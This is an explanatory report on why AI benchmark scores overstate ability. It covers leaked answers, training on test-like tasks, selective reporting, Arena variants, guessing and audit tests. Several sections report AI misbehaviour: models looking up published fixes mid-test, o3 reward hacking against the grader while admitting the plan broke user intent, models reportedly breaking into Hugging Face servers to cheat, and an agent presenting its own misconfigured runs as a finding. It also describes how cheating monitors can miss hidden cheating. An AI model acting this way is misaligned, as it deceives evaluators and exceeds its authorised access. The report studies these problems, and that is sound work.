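### When chasing a score builds ability

Training for a good test can still be an excellent way to learn. A student who works through hundreds of past mathematics papers usually gets better at mathematics. Even Manheim and Garrabrant point out that teaching general test-taking skills weakens the link between two tests but need not make the overall outcome worse.

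Whether the objection holds depends largely on how hard it is to learn the skill compared with taking a shortcut. If a benchmark's questions are public, memorising the answers may be easier than acquiring the skill. Fresh questions make memorising useless, and a program that checks formal proofs accepts a proof only if every step is valid. On tests like these, a developer who wants only a high score may still have to build a model that can do the work. Shortcuts seem harder to find in mathematics than in most fields, and they are much easier to find when essays are marked by an AI judge that favours long answers.

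The ability gained by training for a test also has to extend beyond that test. Economists call two tasks complements if effort on one makes the other easier, and substitutes if it makes the other harder, as *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains. Learning to find errors in short programs probably makes it easier to learn to find them in long ones. But a company has a limited amount of computing power and a limited number of researchers, and those it uses to improve coding aren't available to teach a model to admit ignorance. Training for a coding test can therefore produce real progress in programming and still make a general index overstate the model's other abilities.

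Even where improving a model's real ability takes less effort in the long run, developers will probably take the easy points first. Suppose real ability adds 8 points a year to a model's score, and its developer starts practising the test format, which adds 4 points in the first year and nothing afterwards. The score rises by 12 points in the first year and by 8 in the second. Progress looks 50% too fast in the first year and correct after that, although the score stays 4 points too high. A shared gain from test practice distorts a trend only while the gain is growing, so test practice explains a single jump more easily than a long period of fast progress, unless developers keep finding new shortcuts.

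## How scores rise without a matching rise in ability

For about a year and a half, developers used SWE-bench Verified as the standard test of AI programming. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and abandoned it in February 2026 after finding leaked answers and faulty grading.

### Leaked answers and the end of SWE-bench Verified

Each task in SWE-bench Verified comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the new code solves the problem and breaks nothing else. To build the benchmark, expert engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an older collection, three engineers to each problem, and kept 500.

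Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. SWE-bench Verified was especially exposed to it because the requests, the human fixes and the projects' release notes are all public, and many developers train on public code. A model that has seen a fix is more likely to reproduce it, which raises its score, possibly without the developer intending it.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for such leaks. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task over 15 turns, adapting its approach, while another model judged how much task-specific detail they revealed. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. In one case Gemini needed only the task's ID. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks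 each model could recite, so the test shows that leaks had reached models from three companies but not how much the leaks raised their scores.

Leaked answers help most when the grading is faulty. OpenAI audited 138 problems and found flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests rejected correct solutions that didn't use a particular implementation. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. One set of tests called a new function by a name that appeared nowhere in the task, so a correct fix that used any other name failed, but a model that had memorized the original fix could supply the right one.

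GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. While working on one of them, it wrote that a parameter had probably been added in a later version of the software. The hidden tests required that parameter. The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, which is about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

The audit also implies a ceiling on scores. About 82 of the 500 problems were seriously flawed, so a model that solved all the others but none of those would score about 84%. The leading models were already close to that score.

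OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Its leak test had found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could recite a complete fix. The next day a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, agreed with OpenAI about the broken tasks in the older benchmark but made the same complaint about the new one. By July OpenAI also had doubts about SWE-bench Pro, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Epoch AI now labels its page on the older benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, "Flawed", and version 5.0 of the Artificial Analysis index includes neither benchmark.

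Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail. Leaderboard operators would publish audit results, the unstated requirements in the tests, the checks for leaks, and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The second score would probably be the most useful to a buyer, because it would show whether a model's lead depends on the faulty tasks.

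### Training on tasks that resemble the test

A developer can keep every test question out of its training data and still train on close copies of those questions. The model then learns the format, the tools and the kind of answer that scores well, and some of what it learns is useful only on that test.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model on equal amounts of data but varied the share from conversations on Chatbot Arena, the site where users vote on answers. Raising that share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test in the style of the Arena, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but performance on other tasks improved little.

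Companies that run their own models on the Arena receive every prompt that users send to those models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. The experiment shows how much a company could gain from this data, but not whether Google or OpenAI trained on it.

For agents, the equivalent is a reinforcement-learning environment, a set of automatically graded tasks on which a model can practise. Vetto's recent *ProgramBench Vetted* shows how similar environments and benchmarks have become. In ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, a model gets a program that it can run but not read, and must write new code that behaves the same way. Vetto built 50 more tasks on the same premise. It presents them as a fairer benchmark, but also recommends tasks of this kind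 for reinforcement learning because their many automatic checks give detailed feedback. Practising them is hardly cheating, since rebuilding software is a real skill, but a model trained on hundreds of such tasks would probably do better on ProgramBench than on equally hard work of a different kind.

Small tests are the easiest to target. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 of METR's tasks took people between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models made most of their progress in 2025. METR publishes information about its tasks, so a developer could train on the same topics, perhaps by accident. Succeeding at one more of the 14 tasks would raise the success rate in that range by about seven percentage points.

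Some test practice teaches a model only the answer format. GPQA Diamond is a set of four-option science questions, so random guessing should score 25%. Epoch AI found that Yi-34B-Chat and one of Mistral's models averaged only 15%, because they often failed to write their answers in the required format. Their developers could have raised these scores by about ten points by teaching the models the format and no science. That correction would be fair, because the original scores were too low, but a chart of scores over time would show it as progress in ability.

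Test-like training shows up when a score rises on the familiar test but not on a second test of the same ability.

### Choosing the results and the settings

A company that announces a model decides which results to publish. If it has run twenty benchmarks, it can leave out any where a rival does better.

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models in the first week of September 2026. Marie (2026) notes in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that the published scores alone made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look like the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Claude Fable 5.1. Marie doubts that it was the best, mainly because the companies said so little about the prompts, tools and sampling behind their scores. When Artificial Analysis ran GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 itself that month, the two tied on its overall index, although that index covers much more than coding.

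It can be hard to tell selective reporting from legitimate efforts to fix a benchmark. According to Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), Grok 4.5 had just overtaken OpenAI when OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Pro, and commenters accused the company of changing the exam because it couldn't bear to lose. The timing looks bad, but an outside critic had made much the same complaint about the benchmark in February, and whether a task is broken doesn't depend on who points it out. Companies may simply audit a benchmark more eagerly when they are losing on it.

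Testers can run the same benchmark with different settings. Anthropic reported a score of 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times and got an average of 55%, give or take three points. It attributed the gap to settings but couldn't tell which ones, because testers often don't report their prompts.

Allowing more attempts can similarly raise a score. noze.it's *GPT-6 Astra: has the AGI era really begun?* gives results for SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on its first attempt and 99.2% within four. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% on its first attempt and 68.7% within four. A company could gain 11 to 13 points on a rival, without reporting a false score, by comparing its own four-attempt score with the rival's first-attempt score.

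Whether the four-attempt score is fair depends on the work. A programmer with a reliable automatic check can run a model four times and keep the version that passes, but someone who asks four times for a diagnosis has no such check. Outsiders can correct for all of this by running every model under the same conditions, if they can afford to run the best models.

### Many private variants, one published score

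Chatbot Arena turns users' votes into a rating much like a chess rating. For a time its operator, LMArena, let some developers enter several unreleased variants of a model under other names and then publish the score of only one. The highest of several scores is partly due to luck, so publishing only that score tends to overstate the model's ability.

Singh and colleagues combined records of two million votes on 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to look for unreleased models. They traced 27 such models to Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 to Google, and none to academic laboratories. Meta's total was 43 when they included the separate leaderboard for images.

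To measure the effect of luck, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap is not surprising, but a developer allowed to keep the better score would have moved up four places without any improvement in its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in voters' preferences.

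The gain from 27 variants is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated it in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but the paper gives about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another. Several of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say that Cohere had never tested variants privately before the study.

Llama 4's Arena score reflected tuning as well as luck. When Meta released the models in April 2025, it advertised the score of an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. That version ranked second. The version people could download ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it tightened its policies. Meta said it experiments with many custom variants, and denied training on test sets.

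LMArena also rejected the charge of unfairness in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. It argued that a developer is not treated unfairly when another submits more models for testing. It also saw no sense in publishing scores for unreleased models, since nobody else could try them. It did agree to work on how often each model appears in votes. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including that LMArena permanently publish every score and limit private variants, for example to three at a time.

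LMArena's point about unreleased models is reasonable, but it doesn't remove the bias. Basing the published rating only on new votes cast after release would, because the lucky part of the winner's score would disappear, as it does on any second test. The winner would still be the model that Arena voters liked best out of 27, but that advantage may not extend beyond the Arena.

### Product work that resembles the test

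Developers have ordinary reasons for much of this. Singh and colleagues accept that a company usually ends up with several candidate models, each better at different tasks, and that users' votes are a sensible way to choose between them. OpenAI says contamination is hard to avoid when a benchmark and its source code are public and widely discussed. A company that sells a coding assistant will train it to fix bugs in popular Python projects because customers use those projects, which will also raise the assistant's score on SWE-bench Verified.

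One way to distinguish improving a model from gaming a benchmark is to ask whether the developer would have done the same work if nobody had published the benchmark. Training a model to fix bugs passes this test, while advertising the score of a version that customers can't download fails it. Most other cases are less clear, and outsiders rarely know what a company intended.

They can at least see how widely an improvement spreads. Ordinary product work should also help on other tests and in actual use, while gaming a test mainly raises the score on that test. By that standard, the gain from training on Arena conversations looks narrow. The higher win rate isn't necessarily worthless, since a chatbot that people prefer is in some sense a better chatbot, but it is a mistake to read it as a gain in general ability.

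### Models that look up the answer

A model can also raise its score during the test. An agent with internet access may find the published solution to its task, or find it in the project's stored history. Testers can detect this by reading the record of the agent's actions, or by cutting off access and rerunning the test.

In June 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined how AI models solved SWE-bench Pro problems and retested the models with the web and the project history blocked. DoNews' *Cursor研究发现编程AI在基准测试中频繁“作弊”*, a machine-written news brief, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved an existing fix for 63% of the problems it solved. With access blocked, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

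Opus had retrieved the fixes for about 55% of all the problems, but its score fell by only 14 points when the web was blocked, so it could apparently solve about three-quarters of those problems without looking up the fixes. Counting the runs in which a model cheated would therefore badly overstate how much the cheating raised its score. But blocking the web doesn't remove fixes that a model remembers from training, so 73% may still be too high. Looking up answers helped the weaker model more, so the gap between the two models was 12 points with web access and 19 without.

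In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026), of the security company Dreadnode, found a larger effect in cybersecurity. The study gave 22 models 23 tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They cheated by searching the internet for solutions or looking for the answer in the testing system. All but one of the models cheated, and cheating raised some models' scores as much as fivefold.

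Earlier audits had found much less cheating. The US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and another study found it in 3.4% of successful runs. NIST counted all runs, while Kouremetis's best-known figure, 37.1%, is a share of successful runs only. As a share of all runs, it would be about 15%, still fifty times NIST's figure. Different models, tools and definitions probably explain part of the gap.

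Telling the models not to cheat reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. Kouremetis's measure of the tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more with the warnings than without them. Android Authority's *OpenAI's next model just went rogue and beat a benchmark* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an internal cybersecurity benchmark OpenAI was running.

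### Models that satisfy a faulty grader

An automatic grader checks only what its developers thought to check. For example, an agent asked to write a faster program can get a perfect score without doing so if it can interfere with how the grader compares results or measures time. Researchers call this reward hacking.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, METR's main collection of tasks, and in at least 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it cheated in every run. METR suspects the rate was higher on RE-Bench partly because the model could read the whole scoring program there, though those tasks are also harder.

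Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the cheating. After one run in which o3 cheated, METR asked it ten times whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. Instructions not to cheat made little difference on the task where METR tried them. Even when the prompt described the work as helping scientists, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR offers its human test-takers money for high scores, but knows of only one who cheated in a similar way.

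METR thinks the habit comes from reinforcement learning. The model isn't rewarded for its score on METR's tests, but those tests probably closely resemble the tasks it trained on. So a model can pick up the habit even if its developer never targets METR's tests. The developer doesn't necessarily benefit, since customers don't want code that only appears to work.

METR looked for cheating in two ways. It inspected runs with implausibly high scores, and it had another AI model read the records of runs and flag suspicious ones for people to review. On one set of runs by an older Claude model, the two methods together found five cases. Both caught two of them, the AI monitor alone caught two, and the score check alone caught one. If the methods were independent, this overlap would suggest about six cases in all. But the numbers are tiny, and well-hidden cheating could easily escape both methods,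 so METR warns that its rates may be much too low.

### Guessing

Guessing can raise scores even when the grader makes no mistakes. On a multiple-choice test with four options and no penalty for wrong answers, a model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 70%. A model that knows 40% will score about 55%. Both scores overstate what the models know, and the weaker model gains more from guessing, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 15.

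Models that never decline to answer have an advantage on questions without answer options if only correct answers count. Suppose a model knows half the answers on such a test and could guess another tenth correctly. Guessing raises its score from 50% to 60%. The Artificial Analysis index instead gives up to 10 points for accuracy and 5 for not guessing. Guessing every time would lower the model's total from 10 points to 6, because it would gain 1 point for accuracy but lose all 5 for not guessing.

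### How to count a run that cheated

A tester that finds cheating must decide how to treat those runs. METR normally counts confirmed cheating as failure. It runs each task six times per model, flags suspicious runs using AI models, keyword searches and manual checks, and has several people review the flagged runs.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, that decision mattered more than its performance on the other tasks. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR (2026) found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. The next table shows Sol's 50% time horizon under three ways of counting, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The table's GPT-5.4 figures come from gentic.news, an AI-written news site and a weaker source.

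| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating runs dropped | Cheating counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | | 13 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | over 270 hours |

Sol's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest. At METR's latest doubling time of 89 days, that gap equals more than a year of progress. The choice of figure may also change how models rank. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 (about twelve hours), while 270 hours would put it far ahead. GPT-5.4 is well behind Opus 4.6 by one count and slightly ahead by the other.

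None of the three methods is quite right. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Dropping the runs with cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task properly, and Cursor's results suggest that this is often false, at least when the model cheats by looking up a fix. The assumption may be closer to the truth on very long tasks, where a model could be cheating because it can't do the work.

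METR also has to decide what counts as cheating. In one of its coding tasks, o3 often wrote code to read an answer file that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking but acknowledged that it was unclear whether this was really cheating. The rate of reward hacking also depends on the wording of the prompt and the task, so two careful testers could get different time horizons for the same model.

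METR does not consider any of its three figures for Sol a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones on software and research tasks.

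## How much scores are inflated

Score inflation occurs when test scores rise more than the ability the test is meant to measure. Education researchers measure it with an audit test, a second test of the same ability with no rewards tied to its scores. If students know more, their scores should rise on both tests.

In the 1990s Kentucky paid cash rewards to schools whose results improved, based largely on a state test called KIRIS. Samples of Kentucky students also took the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no consequences for their schools. *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System* (Koretz and Barron, 1998) compared mathematics gains on the two tests from 1992 to 1996. The gains on NAEP were about a quarter as large as those on KIRIS. Fourth-graders gained 0.61 standard deviations on KIRIS and 0.17 on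 NAEP, while eighth-graders gained 0.52 on KIRIS and 0.13 on NAEP.

The other three-quarters may not all be inflation, since the tests cover somewhat different mathematics and teachers may have taught useful things that NAEP leaves out. Students may also try less hard on a test that doesn't count, but that would lower NAEP scores in both years and hardly change the gain. For the same reason, an audit test can be harder than the rewarded test without making the gains look inflated. Many AI studies instead compare the two tests at a single point in time, so they have to show that the tests are equally hard.

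### Fresh copies of old benchmarks

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Researchers had been tuning their models on the original test images for almost a decade. The team collected new images from the same sources and followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them. The accuracy of existing models fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. For the best ImageNet model, the drop equalled about five years of progress.

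A drop like this can come from chance, from tuning to the old images, or from harder new images. Chance could explain only about one point on the new ImageNet test, which has 10,000 images. Recht and colleagues compared models from different years to separate the other two causes. Later models had more opportunity to benefit from tuning, so if tuning were the main cause, progress should look smaller on the new images than on the old ones, but it looked larger.

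| Comparison | Gain on the original or rewarded test | Gain on the new or audit test |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, fourth-grade mathematics | 0.61 standard deviations | 0.17 standard deviations |
| Kentucky, eighth-grade mathematics | 0.52 standard deviations | 0.13 standard deviations |
| CIFAR-10, from an older method to the best model | 12.8 points | 22.4 points |
| ImageNet, from AlexNet to the best model | 26.4 points | 28.2 points |

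The models' ranking hardly changed. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their new images, the scores almost exactly matched the original ImageNet scores, so the researchers attribute most of the drop in scores to the new images being harder.

The comparison of gains depends partly on the scale. On the new images, the best CIFAR-10 model's error rate rose by fewer percentage points (from 1.6% to 4.5%) than that of the older method in the table (from 14.4% to 26.9%), but it nearly tripled, while the older method's less than doubled. The order of the models is stable on either scale, which is strong evidence that a decade of competition on the same images produced real progress.

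Some language models did worse on a new version of GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, than on the original. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024), people wrote 1,205 similar problems, called GSM1k, without AI help. The new problems don't seem harder. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 of them, compared with 4.07 of the old ones. Two language models whose training data predates GSM8K also did about equally well on both sets.

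Scores fell by up to 8 percentage points on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's did worse at almost every size, while the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed little or no drop. Eight points of inflation can reverse the order of two models with similar scores, but it can't make a weak model look like a leading one. Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2-70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

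Leaked questions explain only part of the drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, but one of the models with the largest drops showed little sign of having seen the questions. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training on synthetic data had taught it GSM8K's typical chains of reasoning. Another group of models had seen a few of the questions, yet their scores barely fell.

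### Newer questions

Each new contest supplies questions that a model can't have seen if it finished training before the contest. *MathArena* (Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested models on new mathematics competitions and found strong signs of contamination in results on the 2024 AIME, an American school competition. But the best models also did well on harder contests from 2025. For programming, *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov and colleagues, 2025) collected recent tasks from open-source projects and concluded that leaks may have inflated some models' scores on SWE-bench Verified.

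Private questions provide similar evidence about newer models. Epoch AI shows models' answers to only ten public FrontierMath problems and keeps the rest hidden. Memorised answers are therefore very unlikely to explain why Anthropic's best score on the hardest tier rose from below 10% to 88% in seven months. Companies do advertise their FrontierMath scores and can practise on similar problems, so it isn't an audit test. But a model that learns through practice to solve new problems this difficult has learned a good deal of mathematics.

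### Epoch's test for gaming

Ho and colleagues looked for inflation in the data behind the ECI. They labelled a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight leading AI companies had publicly reported a score on it, and estimated models' capabilities twice, once from these benchmarks and once from the others. If companies train for the benchmarks they report, or publish only flattering results, their models should look more capable on the reported benchmarks.

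They used only benchmarks released since 2024, because the unreported ones tend to be newer and harder. That left nine reported benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and the OTIS Mock AIME, which they compared with the ten unreported benchmarks that had results for the most models. Two separate fits produce two separate scales, so Ho and colleagues put one benchmark, the anchor, in both groups and gave it the same difficulty and slope in each. They repeated the comparison with different anchors and averaged the results over 20 of them. (The paper describes only 19 benchmarks, a discrepancy it doesn't explain.)

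On average, models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about 3 points on the published ECI scale. At the long-run pace of 0.55 units a year, that is about 2.6 months of progress. Ho and colleagues put it at two months, which fits the faster pace they estimated since April 2024.

Even this small difference could be due to chance. Any two groups of benchmarks will differ somewhat, because some benchmarks happen to suit some models. To measure how much, Ho and colleagues divided the benchmarks at random, 100 times for each anchor. Depending on the anchor, between 10% and 37% of random splits produced a difference at least as large as the real one, with an average of 22%. So the result isn't statistically significant evidence of gaming, but with so few benchmarks, this comparison could miss a moderate amount of it.

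The labels "reported" and "unreported" are also imperfect, because a company can train its models on tasks like those in a benchmark without reporting a score on it. GSO-Bench, for example, tests whether models can make software run faster and counts as unreported, but training aimed at SWE-bench Verified could easily help with it. Comparing the two groups of benchmarks misses any gain common to both. The comparison also excludes older public tests such as GSM8K and MATH Level 5, because it covers only recent benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that MATH Level 5 scores need particular caution, because many models have trained on mathematics that may overlap with it.

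A further problem is that the ECI equation estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the same scores. In the earlier example, a benchmark with a slope of 3 and a difficulty of 2.0 gave GPT-4 a score of 23% and GPT-5 a score of 88%. Suppose test practice helps both models as much as an extra 0.2 units of capability would. They then score 35% and 93%, the same as they would without practice if the benchmark's difficulty were 1.8. The fit would therefore lower the benchmark's estimated difficulty and leave both models' estimated capabilities unchanged. Inflation that differs between models can still affect the estimates, but averaging over all the models cancels some of it.

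The 0.12-unit figure is therefore decent evidence that companies' favourite recent benchmarks don't make models look far more capable than other recent benchmarks do. It is not an upper limit on total inflation.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Another approach is to let every model practise before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 models of up to 70 billion parameters. These were base models, which have been through pretraining but not the later stages that turn them into assistants. The researchers wanted to know why models trained after November 2023 scored higher than older ones that had used the same amount of computing power. They fitted this equation:

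*A* = *α*·max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

Here *A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computing power used in pretraining, *c* is the level of log *C* below which models score no better than chance, and *r* is the score expected from chance. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' lead in accuracy at equal computing power. This lead was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

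The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. In a comparison using only older models, the trained models gained a similar lead over copies without the training, and training both groups further removed that lead.

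Much of newer models' lead on MMLU came from its multiple-choice format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues stopped listing the four options and instead checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question, newer models no longer did significantly better than older ones. Newer models also had no lead on two other benchmarks that normally use this second format, but they had a large lead once the researchers rewrote those benchmarks as multiple-choice tests. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice questions and didn't necessarily know more.

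The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on hundreds of thousands of worked problems can teach a model both mathematics and the test format. Equal scores after the same training show that the older models could learn to do as well as the newer ones, but not that they were equally good at mathematics beforehand. People who use a model as released benefit from whatever its developer has already taught it.

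Preparing the models equally also changed their rankings. Models moved by an average of 4.8 places on MMLU and 7.7 on GSM8K, and one moved by 21. The measured improvement in the best scores for a given amount of computing power shrank by about five-sixths. This comparison leaves out gains from using more computing power, so it doesn't show that five-sixths of all AI progress was inflation. It also predates reasoning models.

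*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) extends the method to models trained to reason. Equal preparation normally requires a set of practice questions, and the choice of set affects scores. When Wang and Heckel trained one small model on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, its score on a mathematics test varied by more than 16 points depending on the source. Their alternative starts with reinforcement learning on a single question with a known answer. The model then practises on the benchmark's own questions without seeing the answers, and earns a reward when its answer matches the one it gives most often.

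According to the original papers, specially trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 27 points higher on average than the base model. The lead almost disappeared after the new preparation, in which models practise on the test questions but are given only one correct answer. One answer can't have taught the base model much mathematics, so most of the ability was probably there already. A version that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept a consistent advantage, which suggests that training on a stronger model's work can add real ability. Models did almost as well on questions Wang and Heckel had held back, which suggests that practising on the test questions did little to inflate the scores.

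These experiments used small models, so they can't show how much of a current leading model's reasoning comes from familiarity with the tests. They do show that low scores can also mislead. On a clinical diagnosis benchmark, base models did poorly at first but were about as accurate as doctors after the preparation.

Benchmarks also rank models more similarly when the models are equally prepared. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, before and after training each model for each benchmark. The average Kendall's tau between rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relationship, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. This means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before the training and about 88% of the time after it.

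After the training, a single underlying factor explained 86% of the variation in scores. This supports the idea behind a composite index, since much of the disagreement between benchmarks seems to come from uneven preparation. But the single number it supports would measure what a model could learn to do, while the ECI and the Artificial Analysis index use the scores of models as released, which also depend on preparation.

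### Do open-weight models lose more?

Epoch AI suspects that developers of open-weight models optimise harder for benchmarks. The GSM1k results seem to fit, though the drops may have had more to do with ability than with open weights. Phi and most of the Mistral models with large drops were open, while GPT, Claude and Gemini were closed, but the closed models were also stronger. Mistral Large, a proprietary model, was the only Mistral model without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company protected only its largest model from leaks. They think it more likely that strong models can solve new problems whether or not they have seen the old ones.

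Recent estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones differ by about a factor of two. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) used Artificial Analysis scores to put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Inflated scores on the public index could explain the difference, but Epoch AI's estimate is also older and covers only cybersecurity.

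The two figures can't show that. They are seven weeks apart, and a single strong release can shorten the lag overnight. They also measure different abilities, and open-weight developers may have put less work into hacking than into coding or office tasks. A lag in months also depends on how fast the closed models are improving. If closed models gain 14 points a year on some scale, an open model that trails by 3.5 points is three months behind, but if they gain 7 points a year, it is six months behind.

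Even a modest difference in inflation between open-weight and closed models would distort the measured lag between them. If open-weight models' scores were inflated by an extra 2.6 months, the size of the average difference in Epoch's gaming test, a measured lag of three months would mean a real lag of almost six. To check for such a difference, testers could give open and closed models with similar public scores a private test of the same ability and compare how far each group's scores fall. Testers can run open-weight models on their own computers but usually have to send the questions to the developers of closed models, so a test can stay private from the developers of open models for longer.

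## Whether high scores carry over to real work

A model can get a high score without cheating and still do worse at real work than the score suggests, because a test leaves out much of what makes work hard. METR began its 2025 paper on time horizons by noting that the real-world meaning of benchmark performance "remains unclear". Since then, several groups have given AI models real work and asked people to judge the results.

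### What a test leaves out

The writer of a benchmark question has usually already done the hardest part of the job, which is deciding what to do. The question contains everything the model needs, a program marks the answer, and no later work depends on it. In real work, a client may not know what they want, many of the relevant facts may be known only to a colleague, and an early mistake can spoil everything built on it.

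*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment that Epoch AI had GPT-6 Astra carry out. Astra set the token budget too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then treated these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A bad setting on a benchmark lowers the score by a few points, but in this experiment it would have misled anyone who trusted the write-up.

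Bean and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and recommended eight ways to make such tests more valid. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) say the review examined whether each test is a sound measure of the ability it stands for, such as whether HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, measures coding ability. A review of test design can show that a score is a poor measure of an ability, but finding out how far the score is from performance at work requires comparing the two.

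### Code that passes and code that people accept

Programming allows a fairly direct comparison between benchmark scores and real work, because a software project's maintainers decide whether to merge each proposed change, called a pull request (PR), into the main version. In March 2026, METR published a note called *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) links to the note as part of METR's work on how benchmark success translates into real-world impact.

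A maintainer may reject working code because it is hard to read, ignores the project's conventions or will cause trouble later. Automated tests rarely check for these problems. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found tests that rejected correct code. A score can therefore overstate how much of a model's code is usable and understate how much of it works, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

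METR also measured whether AI tools save programmers time. In its 2025 trial, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they used early-2025 AI tools, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, a machine-written summary of METR's website.

In February 2026 METR reported that more recent models seemed to speed developers up materially rather than slow them down. Some developers had refused to take part or withheld certain tasks because they expected AI to speed up that work, so METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than in its raw data.

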